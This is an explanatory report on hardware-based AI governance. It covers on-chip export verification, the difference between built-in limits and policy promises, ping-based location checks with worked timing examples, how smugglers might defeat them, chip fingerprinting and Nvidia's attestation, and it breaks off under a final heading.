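# Architectural guarantees and policy promises in hardware-based AI governance

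## Hardware-based AI governance and the two kinds of limit

Hardware-based AI governance means using AI chips, or equipment attached to them, to help enforce rules about AI. These chips are specialised processors, mostly housed in data centres, that companies use to train and run large AI models. A government that licenses the export of these chips might want proof that they are still in the country named on the licence. Two states with a treaty might each want proof that the other is not training a model above an agreed size. Several research groups have proposed getting this proof from the chips themselves, and some would also have the chips stop working when their holder breaks the rules. Critics reply that a chip with these abilities is a tool of surveillance and control, or will become one.

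Whether the critics are right about a given design depends largely on what kind of limits it has. Some limits are built into the design and hold whatever the operator wants, while others depend on someone keeping a promise to respect them. Advocates tend to describe both kinds in the same words, often "privacy-preserving", so telling them apart requires looking at how the system works.

### Why chips attract regulation

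An AI model needs data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms cost almost nothing to copy and send abroad, but chips are physical objects that a supplier can refuse to sell. For this reason, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, call hardware a promising place to apply rules. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that large training runs draw so much power that outsiders can detect them, and that the number of arithmetic operations in a run gives a rough measure of what the finished model can do.

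Few firms make these chips. O'Gara and colleagues point to Nvidia in design, TSMC in fabrication and ASML in manufacturing equipment. They also note that high-end AI chips were less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at them would affect few other chips. High-end chips are also expensive, and Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $15.0 billion in its 2023 fiscal year to $115.3 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. Sales this large leave records, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* uses to estimate chip numbers for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The total in January 2026 was above 15 million "H100 equivalents", a unit based on the performance of one Nvidia chip, The Decoder reported in *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Huawei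 is Chinese, so American allies do not control the whole supply, and Ansari expects the industry's concentration, on which hardware rules depend, to weaken.

Counting chips in total is much easier than knowing where any one of them is. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recounts the case of a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Compliance with rules about use is also hard to verify. The EU's AI Act imposes extra requirements for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK all lacked an independent technical way to check the figures that developers report.

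### What the chips would do

*Secure, Governable Chips*, published by CNAS in January 2024, was an early statement of the whole idea. Its example design puts a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module checks that the chip's low-level software is valid and current and, where the rules require one, that the chip has a current operating licence. If a check fails, the module blocks the chip. CNAS wanted this hardware to support both verification, in which another party can check a user's claim about how the chip is used, and enforcement, through licences that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically.

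Later work describes specific functions for the hardware. A chip could prove its location by answering signals from servers at known places, since the delay limits how far away it can be. It could also report its use, such as how much computation a training run took or how many chips worked on it together. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and power, but Ansari considers them weak evidence against a determined cheat because firmware can access them and they were designed for debugging. Under offline licensing, as CNAS describes it, the chip uses up its licence as it performs operations and then slows down or turns off. The issuer can therefore disable a chip by declining to renew its licence. O'Gara and colleagues also mention deactivating chips that turn up in countries under export control.

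Much of this has yet to be fully developed. Ansari sorts 20 proposed mechanisms by function and readiness and finds that the ones a treaty would need most, such as tamper-resistant metering on the chip, are the least mature. In 2024, CNAS estimated that the necessary engineering would take leading firms 18 months to four years.

CNAS also anticipated the surveillance charge, writing that on-chip governance "does not require secret monitoring of users or insecure 'back doors'". Even if a design can omit these features, a particular chip may contain them, or its maker could add them later. In the same report, CNAS counts it as an advantage that the mechanisms, once installed, "would allow for rapid and flexible responses" to new threats, but a chip owner may well see that flexibility as the problem.

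### Keys, signatures, hashes and firmware

Nearly every proposal relies on a few tools from cryptography. A *key pair* is two linked numbers: a private key, which the holder keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. Working out the private key from the public key should be impractical. A *digital signature* is a number computed from a message and a private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature was made with the matching private key and that the message has not changed since.

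A signature proves which device a message came from, but not that the message is true or new. A device in Singapore can validly sign a statement that it is in Germany. To check that an answer is new, a verifier normally sends a fresh random number and has the device sign it along with the answer, so that a recording of an earlier answer fails the check.

A hash function turns data of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a *hash*. Changing one letter of the input gives an entirely different hash, so two parties can check that they have the same software by comparing a few dozen characters instead of gigabytes. A hash can also commit someone to a piece of information before they reveal it. But if a device publishes the hash of a country's name, anyone can hash the names of all the countries and see which one matches. The usual remedy is to combine the name with a long, secret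 random number before hashing.

*Firmware* is the low-level software that runs a chip. To update it, the manufacturer hashes the new firmware and signs the hash with a private key. The chip has carried the matching public key since manufacture, and it accepts the update only if the signature is valid. In one design that Ansari describes, the public keys sit in read-only memory, where no later software can alter them. This stops thieves and intruders from loading their own code, and it stops the chip's owner from removing a reporting function. But the permanent key restricts only who can rewrite the firmware, so whoever holds the private key can still change what the firmware does. Under the CNAS design, users "would have no choice but to update", so they could not keep an older version.

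### Two fears

The verifier, which may be a regulator, a chipmaker or a treaty partner, wants evidence about a chip. It fears deception, since the chip may have moved, its reports may be forged, or someone may have opened the package and rewired it. The chip owner, the party that holds the chip, fears that the mechanism will reveal more than the owner agreed to or will switch the chip off.

A mechanism can protect against one fear without addressing the other. A tamper-proof box that logged every job on a chip and sent the log to a regulator would be hard to deceive, but it would give the owner no privacy. If the owner instead typed the chip's country into a web form once a month, the form would reveal very little but would also prove nothing. The owner's worries about exposing data and being shut down are also separate, since an offline licence may send no data and still bring a data centre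 to a halt.

The early literature focuses more on the verifier's concerns. CNAS defines an adversary as anyone who tries to circumvent or compromise an on-chip mechanism. This definition covers a smuggler but fits poorly on a government that leaves the mechanism intact and uses it for more than it announced. O'Gara and colleagues want protection against attackers up to and including states, but they also warn that careless designs could give governments a new way to watch citizens and suppress legitimate activity. Part of their answer to this government misuse is "guardrails" on how third parties access and act on information, which are rules for people to follow.

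Computer scientists have worked on the general problem since 1994 under the name "multilateral security". Danezis, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2014) explain in *Privacy and Data Protection by Design* that system designers usually serve a system's owners and operators and neglect its end users. Under multilateral security, every party states its own security and privacy goals, and the designer then chooses mechanisms that take all of them into account. This matters to chip owners because users cannot secure a system involving several parties from their side alone, so the design has to include the options they need.

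### What holds a limit in place

The maker of a small device soldered next to an AI chip might say that the device "only reports the country". At least five different devices fit that description.

In the first, a satellite receiver works out the device's coordinates and sends them every hour to the maker's server, which stores the full history of the chip's movements. The maker passes only the country's name to the regulator. This limit is a *policy promise*, because it lasts only as long as the maker, and any court or legislature with power over the maker, keeps to it.

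The second device converts the coordinates into a country code itself and sends only the code. This is an improvement because no history of coordinates builds up elsewhere. But firmware does the conversion, so the maker's next signed update could make the device send the coordinates instead. The owner has a technical limit until that update arrives, and only a promise about what the update will contain. People easily mistake this design for a stronger guarantee because part of its protection is technical.

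The third has no updatable firmware. A fixed circuit does the conversion, and its only output is eight bits, once a day. Eight bits can take 256 values, enough for the 249 country codes in the international standard and little else. This is a limit by *construction*. But if the circuit can vary the second of the day at which it transmits, the 86,400 possible times can carry about 16 more bits. A position accurate to ten metres, anywhere on Earth, takes about 43 bits, so a circuit built to leak could reveal one in three days while always sending the correct country code. Engineers call such a hidden path a covert channel. Transmitting at a fixed time closes this one, but signatures can hide another, because many schemes mix a fresh random number into each signature and the device supplies that number. All of this assumes that the factory built the circuit as designed.

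The fourth relies on *mathematics*. The device keeps its coordinates private and sends a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic argument that shows the coordinates lie inside a certain border and reveals nothing else about them. This limit depends on the assumption that certain calculations are too hard to carry out, and it does not guarantee that the coordinates were genuine.

The fifth has no satellite receiver and relies on *physics*. No signal travels faster than light, so a device that answers a server in Frankfurt within a thousandth of a second is at most 150 kilometres away. The owner cannot get around this limit, but it protects the verifier, not the owner. CNAS describes country-level checks of this type as working "without revealing sensitive, precise location data", but whether the owner gets that privacy depends on how many servers send signals and where they are, which the operator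 decides.

Limits set by physics, mathematics or construction are *built-in limits*, also called architectural guarantees. Promises can also restrain a government for decades, as when an active court enforces a statute, but they fail differently from built-in limits. Danezis and colleagues observe that penalties for breaking data-protection law usually come only after the breach or misuse. Most real mechanisms combine both kinds of limit, and a single promise in the wrong place can make the other limits ineffective.

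Four questions help to find that place. What is the most the mechanism could reveal or do? Who can check that? Who can change it later? Would anyone notice the change?

The first question is about what the device can do, whatever its purpose. If a wire runs from the country device to the chip's power supply, the device can shut the chip down, even if its maker has never mentioned this. On the second, outsiders often cannot easily check the device, because examining a finished circuit requires a laboratory and reading firmware requires the maker's consent. The answer to the third is whoever holds the signing key, and anyone who can give that person orders. On the fourth, a detail of the design can matter more than any promise. If the device sends its eight bits unencrypted, the owner can read every message and notice a ninth bit. If it encrypts them so that only the maker can read them, the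 message is protected from outsiders, but the owner cannot see whether it has changed.

### Privacy by design and its critics

The idea that protection should be built into a system is much older than AI chips. Spiekermann and Cranor (2009), in *Engineering Privacy*, distinguished "privacy-by-policy", which gives people notice and choice about how their data is used, from "privacy-by-architecture", which collects less identifiable data and keeps storage and processing on the user's own device. The better-known phrase, *privacy by design*, comes from Ann Cavoukian, then Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, who dates the concept to the 1990s.

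Cavoukian's *Privacy by Design* sets out seven principles. Designers should prevent harm in advance, make privacy the default setting, embed it in the design, avoid trading it against other functions, secure data from collection to destruction, keep the system open to view, and put the user's interests first. Two of these principles bear directly on the four questions. The default-setting principle includes data minimisation, the rule that a system should collect as little personal information as it can. The openness principle makes an operator's promises "subject to independent verification". The international conference of privacy commissioners endorsed privacy by design in a 2010 resolution, and the European Union later wrote a version into Article 25 of its General Data Protection Regulation. As *Data Protection by Design and by Default* notes, both extend beyond technology to business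 strategies and organisational practices, so policy promises count towards them too.

Engineers found the principles hard to use. As Danezis and colleagues remark, the principles describe the properties of a good system but not what to build. Seda Gürses, Carmela Troncoso and Claudia Diaz pressed the objection further in a 2011 paper. In *Engineering Privacy by Design*, a talk on the same argument, Diaz says that the principles "remain vague" and that data minimisation is the necessary first step in applying them. Without that step, an organisation can complete a checklist without reducing the risks. The dispute is over emphasis, since Cavoukian's principles include data minimisation as one item under one heading, while the critics treat it as the foundation.

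Troncoso (2017), in *privacy-preserving systems*, uses the example of a road toll. In the ordinary design, each car sends its movements to the toll authority, which calculates the bill, and drivers have to trust the authority with their location data. But the authority needs the locations only to calculate the amount owed, so the car can do the calculation and send the total. Because the driver controls the car and might understate the bill, the car also sends cryptographic commitments to its locations and prices, which hide the values but prevent the driver from changing them later. It adds zero-knowledge proofs that the prices follow the official tariff. The commitments let the authority add up the hidden prices and compare the sum with the bill. These checks don't detect a driver who unplugs the car's toll unit, so the authority would also need outside evidence, such as roadside cameras.

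Troncoso then calls data minimisation "a bad metaphor". The car holds as much location data as before, but the driver has to place less trust in other people. Troncoso's later work with Gürses and Diaz makes reducing that trust the overall goal. Gürses makes a similar distinction in *Can You Engineer Privacy?*, published in Communications of the ACM. One school of privacy research tries to reduce trust in the organisations that process data, partly by avoiding any single point of failure and by opening code to public scrutiny. Another relies on those organisations and tries to make their procedures transparent.

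The toll has the same two-sided structure as a chip that reports to a regulator. The critics' approach carries over fairly well to such a chip, even though its owner's secrets are more often models and trade information than personal data. It carries over less well to licensing, because data minimisation only limits what a verifier can learn, and an operator that collects no data can still switch the chip off.

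## Checking a chip's location by timing signals

A chip's location is closer to being routinely checked than anything else the chip might prove about itself. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which lets customers prove each chip's identity and location. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The tool supplies records for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would legally require location checks.

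In October 2026 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) assessed five ways to check where a chip is: inspecting it in person, having the owner mail it in, inspecting it by video, using inventory software, and geolocation. Jacob Feldgoise, a co-author of the report, explained the findings to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. CSET asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only in-person inspection and one kind of geolocation, which times signals between the chip and trusted servers, met all four criteria. CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to model what these two methods would cost and how many diverted chips each would detect. Inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than timing did. Feldgoise still sees "serious limitations" in timing. The four criteria also don't cover what a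 method reveals about the chip's owner.

Satellite navigation is more precise than timing but much easier to fool. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published in 2024 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, is the fullest early account of the options. It cites researchers who built a working GPS-spoofing device for about $200. It also says chips deep inside a data centre are unlikely to receive satellite signals reliably. Inferring a location from nearby networks is no safer, since one demonstration of spoofing those networks cost less than $120.

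### From a reply time to a distance

Ping-based location verification relies on a *landmark server*, a trusted computer at a known place. The chip holds a private key in protected hardware, and its manufacturer has certified the matching public key. One check has four steps:

1. The landmark picks a fresh random number, notes the time and sends the number to the chip.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key.
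3. The chip sends the signature back.
4. The landmark notes the time of arrival and checks the signature against the public key.

The chip cannot answer early because the number is fresh. Most AI chips cannot communicate over a network by themselves, so a neighbouring general-purpose processor has to relay the messages. An anonymous implementation plan, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, requires that this processor only relay signatures and never make them. If the processor is in one country and the AI chip in another, the time messages take to travel between them adds to the delay the landmark measures.

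To turn the time into a distance, let *T* be the total time on the landmark's clock, *p* the time the chip spends processing, *v* the top speed of the signal and *d* the distance between landmark and chip. The signal covers at least *d* on the way out and at least *d* on the way back, so travel alone takes at least 2*d*/*v*. Therefore *T* ≥ 2*d*/*v* + *p*, which rearranges to

*d* ≤ *v* × (*T* − *p*) / 2.

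The landmark measures the round-trip time *T*, but the chip's processing time *p* is an assumption. If the operator subtracts more time than the chip used, the bound comes out too small, and a chip that has moved may pass the check. At the speed of light in fibre, each millisecond of error takes 100 km off the bound. Setting *p* to zero is always safe and only loosens the bound.

The speed *v* could be that of light in ordinary glass fibre, about 200 km per millisecond, or in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. No signal can exceed the vacuum speed. The fibre speed is a limit only if the signal went through ordinary fibre, and a satellite laser link, for example, could exceed it.

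Congestion and detours slow many replies. Under the anonymous plan, each landmark therefore repeats the measurement, typically 20 times, and keeps the fastest result. Any delay makes the chip look farther away, so the fastest reply gives the tightest bound on its distance.

### A chip declared in Malaysia

Marketplace's *why would the us location track ai chips* (2025) gives the example of a company that assembles servers and sells them to a Malaysian AI start-up. Feldgoise points out in the piece that a buyer who appears legitimate may really be in China, and then "the server ends up in Hong Kong or in Shenzhen".

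Suppose an owner declares a chip in Kuala Lumpur, and the nearest landmark is in Singapore, about 300 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore. The fastest reply takes 8 milliseconds, including 1 for the chip to sign it, which leaves 7 for the round trip. At fibre speed, about 200 km per millisecond, the chip is at most 200 × 7 / 2 = 700 km from Singapore. At vacuum speed, it is at most 1,050 km away. Both limits are well above the true distance because cables bend and routers take time, but they still rule out Shenzhen.

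A chip in Shenzhen could not respond as quickly, because its signals would need at least 26 milliseconds for a round trip through ordinary fibre and at least 17.3 milliseconds by any means.

| Travel time, out and back | Farthest at fibre speed | Farthest at vacuum speed | Could the chip be in Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 ms | 700 km | 1,050 km | No |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Only with a link faster than ordinary fibre |
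| 40 ms | 4,000 km | 6,000 km | Yes |

The slow reply in the last row does not show that the chip is in China, because a chip in Kuala Lumpur with a poor connection could take just as long. Only a fast reply clears the owner of suspicion, so in practice the owner has to maintain a connection fast enough to produce one.

The Chinese island province of Hainan is closer to Singapore than Shenzhen is, with its nearest point about 2,000 km away. Ruling out Hainan requires a travel time below 20 milliseconds at fibre speed or 13.3 milliseconds at vacuum speed.

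Whether the check assumes fibre speed or vacuum speed can change its result. IAPS worked through an example with real network data, using a landmark in Osaka and a chip in Tokyo. The one-way signal time was 4.665 milliseconds, which put the chip within 933 km at fibre speed, and IAPS concluded that it was implausible for the chip to be in China. For a chip in Shanghai, the time was 24.24 milliseconds and the bound was 4,848 km, which called for an investigation. At vacuum speed, however, the Tokyo chip's bound grows to about 1,400 km, and Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka. This strict bound therefore can't rule out Shanghai, so the honest owner also fails the check and needs a closer landmark. IAPS expects such failures to be common at vacuum speed, perhaps in more than half of cases.

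### What the timing secures

An owner can delay a chip's reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. A fast reply therefore limits how far away the responding chip can be, but a slow reply doesn't show that it is far away. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, call round-trip time "one-sided evidence" for this reason.

Calibration is one way to weaken the guarantee. In the anonymous plan, landmarks ping one another across known distances and fit a curve that about 95% of the observations fall below. The curve then converts each delay into a maximum distance. Ordinary internet traffic is slower than light in fibre, so these distances are smaller and more useful than the physical bound, but they are no longer physical limits. Suppose that traffic in a region usually travels at half of fibre speed. A calibrated landmark in Singapore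 would convert a 26-millisecond round trip into a maximum of 1,300 km, so a chip in Shenzhen that replied in that time over a direct private line would appear to be outside China.

Such lines can be rented, and IAPS puts the price of a strand of "dark fibre", cable that its owner has left unused, at roughly $100 to $1,500 per mile per month. Dark fibre avoids congestion and detours, so it defeats a calibrated curve. But it carries light no faster than other fibre, so the 200 km bound still holds. A smuggler would need something like a laser link to beat that bound, and no link can beat the bound set by the speed of light in a vacuum.

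Some systems estimate a chip's most likely position rather than only bounding it. An attacker can mislead these systems by delaying replies to some landmarks, which shifts the estimate away from them. IAPS cites experiments from 2010 in which attackers moved an apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection. If a system only computes a bound, added delay just enlarges the circles that bound the chip's location.

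The check depends on the landmarks reporting accurate times, but someone who controls a landmark can make it report any time they like. In a study that IAPS describes, controlling a third of the landmarks was enough to shift the estimated position by about 700 km. Landmarks inside a restricted country would give better precision there, but that country's agents could easily reach them.

Timing also can't locate a chip that is switched off. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) note that the method works only once the chip is installed and connected, so it would miss a diversion during shipping or storage. They still rate its effectiveness as high. A rudimentary version has already worked on Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia is building its own version, which times replies to servers that the company runs.

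The most serious gap is that the formula bounds the distance to whatever device made the signature, and the timing can't show whether that device is the chip. If someone copies the private key out of the chip, a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur can answer every ping in 7 milliseconds while the chip works in Shenzhen.

### Can better timing replace the key?

Cryptographers had already asked whether position could be proved without a key. *Position Based Cryptography* (Chandran, Goyal and colleagues, 2009) begins with the example of a bank teller, whose role customers know from the teller's place behind a bullet-proof window rather than from credentials. The paper proves that no protocol for proving position without a key is secure if several adversaries work together. *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (2010) explains that this holds even if the adversaries cannot solve hard mathematical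 problems, so a harder puzzle would not help.

The attack is easiest to follow on a straight line, with a verifier at each end and a chip that is supposed to be in the middle. Each verifier sends half of a puzzle, timed so that both halves reach the middle together. The chip combines them and immediately sends the answer to both verifiers. In the attack, two cheats replace the chip, one to the left of the middle and one to the right. The left-hand cheat receives the left half early, keeps a copy and passes it on. The right-hand cheat does the same with the right half. The left-hand cheat gets the missing half later than a chip in the middle would, but is closer to the left verifier, so the answer's shorter trip exactly makes up for the delay. The same happens on the right, so both answers arrive on time even though neither cheat is in the middle.

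Requiring the answer to be signed with a secret key stops this attack unless both cheats have copies of the key. If only the left-hand cheat has the key, the signature reaches the left verifier on time but arrives late at the right verifier, which is farther away.

A chip smuggler with a stolen key would not need a partner, since one copy of the key at the declared site is enough. The theorem still matters because it shows that neither more landmarks nor a cleverer exchange of messages could make up for a leaked key. An ordinary ping system can check the owner's promise not to move the chip only as reliably as the chip's hardware resists being opened.

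Chandran and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that adversaries can store only a limited part of what they receive. *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* calls this setting "relatively hard to justify in practice". Another possibility is to use quantum particles. Nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state, so a cheat cannot keep one and also pass it on. But *The Garden-Hose Game* (2011) reports a proof that no quantum scheme is secure without some limit on the adversaries. It also studies how many pairs of entangled particles the cheats would need to share beforehand. Measurements of entangled particles are correlated in ways that ordinary objects cannot match.

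*Quantum Position Verification with Remote Untrusted Devices* (Kavuri, Zhang et al., 2026) reports a working experiment with two verifiers placed 195 metres apart. The protocol ran 335 times over two days, for two or four minutes each time. In every trial, one verifier and the device under test measured entangled particles. The verifiers' challenges together determined which measurement the device had to make. The verifiers timed its replies and tested whether the results were more strongly correlated than any cheats with prearranged answers could achieve.

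The experiment confined the device to a region 2.47 times smaller, along the line between the verifiers, than the best classical protocol could. The region was also 4.53 times smaller by volume than that of a classical protocol with the same delays. The security proof doesn't require trust in the quantum equipment, but it does require trustworthy clocks and distance measurements. For the version tested, it also assumes that cheaters share very little entanglement before each trial. Longer challenges would protect against cheaters who share more. The experiment shows what physics permits, but export officials cannot use the method for now. AI chips have no equipment for measuring entangled particles, and the experiment's 195 metres is far less than the distance between Singapore and Kuala Lumpur.

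### Fingerprints in place of keys

A more immediate response to stolen keys is to identify the chip by its physical quirks. Tee and Happel (2026) observe in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia did not design the protection around its chips' keys to withstand advanced attackers with physical access to the chip. Laboratory tools such as focused ion beams might extract the keys. But manufacturing leaves tiny differences between chips of the same model, and these are much harder to transfer to another device.

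The method has many small processors inside the chip race to read and increase a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed varies from chip to chip. A random number, called a seed, selects which threads take part and how long each one waits, so every seed produces a different fingerprint. Before the sale, the manufacturer would record each chip's fingerprints for many seeds. Later, a landmark would send the chip one of these seeds, unused until then, and compare the fingerprint it returns with the record.

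Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200 chips and ran the function ten times on each with two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. They used eight of every ten runs as the record and tried to identify the chip from the other two. They identified the right chip from a single run 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval that extends down to 98.5%. In a country with 100,000 chips, even a small error rate would produce many false alarms, and they say that larger numbers of chips would probably require more fingerprints per chip. They have not yet shown that fingerprints survive transport, ageing and changes in temperature.

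Timing is a harder problem. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, all of which is processing time in the distance formula. A thief who ran the function 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, more than a signal needs to travel from Singapore to Shenzhen and back through fibre. Tee and Happel mention overclocking and better code as ways to gain time, but they tested how accurately the function identifies chips, not how steady its running time is. Unless its running time becomes far shorter or almost perfectly predictable, the function can show which chip answered but little about where that chip is.

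Unlike a key, which the manufacturer can replace, a chip's fingerprint comes from manufacturing differences that the owner cannot change. Anyone who obtains the record of the fingerprint and can run code on the chip could recognise the chip for as long as the fingerprint stays stable.

### How finely landmarks can locate a chip

CNAS's claim that such checks reveal no precise location is true in the Malaysian example, which uses a single landmark. The 700 km circle around Singapore covers all of peninsular Malaysia and a large part of Sumatra, and the timing doesn't show the chip's direction from the landmark. A second landmark adds a second circle, and the chip must be where the two overlap. Each additional landmark can shrink the overlap.

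Alpay and Alpay tested this from the position of a customer who rents a chip and wants to know whether it is where the cloud company says. In one run with times from 30 landmarks, the tightest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. The test could not tell the claimed site in Sofia from Reykjavik, but it rejected nine other cities, most of them on other continents.

The test of an Nvidia B200 used more landmarks, drawn from RIPE Atlas, a public network of measurement devices with published positions. Of the 169 devices that responded, one was excluded because it gave a physically impossible time, probably because its registered position was wrong. Measurements from the other 168 placed the chip within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 decoy sites. The nearest device had a round-trip time of 0.79 milliseconds, which by itself puts the chip within 79 km of that device. An older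 chip, a V100, had fewer landmarks nearby, so the result was looser, at 270 km from the declared site, but all 11 decoys were still ruled out.

These figures compare the measurements with the cloud company's own claim, and nobody in the study was trying to cheat. The probes timed an ordinary network connection to the host machine, so they located the host rather than the chip. A separate measurement of the chip's internal memory delays identified the chip. The study is still convincing as a privacy test, because the measurements used neither a manufacturer's key nor privileged access to the machine. The host did not answer standard pings, so the probes used an open port. An owner could set the firewall to admit only listed landmarks, but outsiders could still time the data centre's public routers.

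If the only aim is to catch smugglers, IAPS estimates that several dozen landmark servers would cover the world. South America, Western Europe and other regions far from restricted countries would need only a few each, while in East Asia each landmark might cover a single city or subregion. IAPS tentatively estimates that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, and expects the whole scheme to cost less than $1 million over several years.

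Avellar and Grunewald give higher figures of under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Some of that may be for staff and software, but at the highest of IAPS's annual prices, $2.5 million would keep more than 380 servers running for a year. The anonymous plan cites research that located machines to within 100 km in Europe using 80 landmarks, and with similar precision in the United States using 450. The newer budget could therefore pay for a network much more precise than a country-level check requires.

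There are also reasons to want the finer network. IAPS writes that these mechanisms "would not allow any kind of invasive, unilateral monitoring", but its report also lists uses such as finding a chip with no prior idea of its location and detecting large clusters that may be training AI models. IAPS says that detecting clusters would be impractical without a resolution of a few kilometres. Finer resolution is also needed near some borders. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, and telling them apart requires landmarks close to the chip. Owners near a restricted country would therefore lose the most privacy, even if the operator only wanted to know which country the chip was in.

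### Blurring the answer

An owner can partly choose how much to reveal about a chip's location, because the owner can always add delay. In the Malaysian example, travel takes 7 milliseconds. If the owner holds every reply for another 5, the radius of the circle around Singapore grows from 700 to 1,200 km at fibre speed and from 1,050 to 1,800 km at vacuum speed. Neither larger circle reaches Hainan, so the chip is still provably outside China, but its position is much less certain.

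Random delays added by the owner do not work well, because the landmark repeats the measurement and keeps the fastest reply. A fixed delay of 5 milliseconds affects all landmarks equally, so it cancels out when the operator subtracts one landmark's time from another's, and the differences still indicate which landmarks are closer. A dishonest owner could manipulate this estimate, but it would still reveal an honest owner's location.

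A better method is to pad every reply to the same total. If each landmark always receives its answer after exactly 12 milliseconds of apparent travel, the timing shows only that the chip is within 1,200 km of that landmark, assuming fibre speed. After measuring the normal travel time to each landmark, the owner could add the padding with equipment at the edge of the data centre, without changing the chip or asking the manufacturer. More landmarks would still narrow the position somewhat, because the chip must lie where their circles overlap, but a nearby landmark would no longer reveal that the chip is close.

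The operator decides whether owners may pad their replies. The anonymous plan suggests a maximum delay above which the system checks the chip again. A limit of 13 milliseconds of travel would let the owner in Kuala Lumpur add up to 6 milliseconds, and a limit of 8 would allow only 1. The operator can lower the limit at any time, though the owner would notice because padded replies would start to fail. Even before the limit is lowered, an owner in Gdansk has almost no room for padding, because light in fibre travels to Kaliningrad and back in a single millisecond.

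### What else a reply gives away

Besides its timing, a reply reveals the network address it came from, which usually identifies the company that provides the connection and often the region. An owner who pads every reply with extra delay therefore hides little if the replies come from an ordinary address. The anonymous plan would check suspicious results against the route the messages took and against information from internet providers.

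The signature has to identify the chip. Because the same key signs every reply, the operator can also link the replies into a history, and the registry of chips and buyers that IAPS recommends would connect that history to a company's name. A lasting change in the usual delay suggests that someone has moved the chip, and IAPS counts detecting such moves as a benefit. But the history could also reveal when a company that follows export rules opened a new site or sold equipment.

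A reply also shows that the chip is switched on and connected. Frequent checks would record when it was running, and the number of chips replying from one site would indicate the owner's computing power there. Avellar and Grunewald's version exposes less of this because BIS would periodically ask the exporter or user to start the exchange, rather than letting landmarks query chips at any time.

The exchange does not need to carry any information about the models or data on the chip. Dishonest firmware could still use the timing of its replies as a covert channel, and the owner would see only what looked like normal network variation. Padding every reply to the same total response time at the edge of the data centre would close this channel, but it would also hide the distance, which the check needs to measure. It would not close any covert channel in the signature itself.

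An operator could keep only a yes or no for each chip and discard the rest. That would be a policy promise, because the landmarks still receive the addresses, times and identities, and the owner cannot see what happens to that data afterwards. The owner can, however, see which landmarks connect to the chip. In the anonymous plan, the first landmark passes the chip's address to other landmarks near the chip's claimed location, and the owner's firewall has to let them in. An owner who logs these connections can count the landmarks and would notice if the number rose from three to thirty.

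## Attesting what a chip is and how it is used

Timing a signed reply shows roughly how far away the signing device is, but almost nothing else about it. Attestation provides some of the missing information. The chip signs a statement about its identity and firmware, and a verifier anywhere can check the signature. Some researchers want these statements to also cover what the chip has been doing, which is much harder.

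Nvidia developed attestation for its data-centre chips with cloud customers in mind. A hospital that rents a chip may worry that the cloud company's staff could read its patient records. Trusted execution environments are protected parts of a processor that are meant to keep code and data safe from the machine's operator. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a version in which the hardware encrypts the customer's memory with keys that the operator's software never holds. The hardware also encrypts the links between chips, so the protection can cover several chips working together. In April 2026, Ansari had still described the protection as limited to one chip at a time, far too few for a large training run. Attestation gives customers evidence that the protection is real, which they need before sending any data.

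### From a fused key to a signed report

Nvidia has published few details of the process. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced it together from patents, the open parts of Nvidia's software and experiments on an H100. In simplified form, it has five steps:

1. The factory burns a secret *device key*, different for every chip, into fuses that nobody can rewrite. Only a security processor inside the chip can read it.
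2. When the chip starts, it checks Nvidia's signature on its firmware. It then mixes its fused secret with hashes of the firmware to make a second key, the *attestation key*. Different firmware would produce a different key.
3. The verifier checks a chain of five certificates, which are signed statements that a key is genuine. The first covers the attestation key and carries the device key's signature. The last is Nvidia's own root certificate. The verifier also asks an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of them.
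4. The verifier sends a fresh random number. The chip returns a report that contains this number and 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a setting. The attestation key signs the report.
5. The verifier downloads Nvidia's reference values for the firmware versions named in the report and compares them with the hashes. If one doesn't match, the chip fails.

Three of the five certificates reach the verifier through the *driver*, the server software that controls the chip. Someone who tampered with the driver could swap in a false root certificate, so the verifier uses its own copy.

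Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* calls the reference values "golden" measurements. The IETF, an internet standards body, gives the address of the service where anyone can list and download these values.

### What a valid report leaves out

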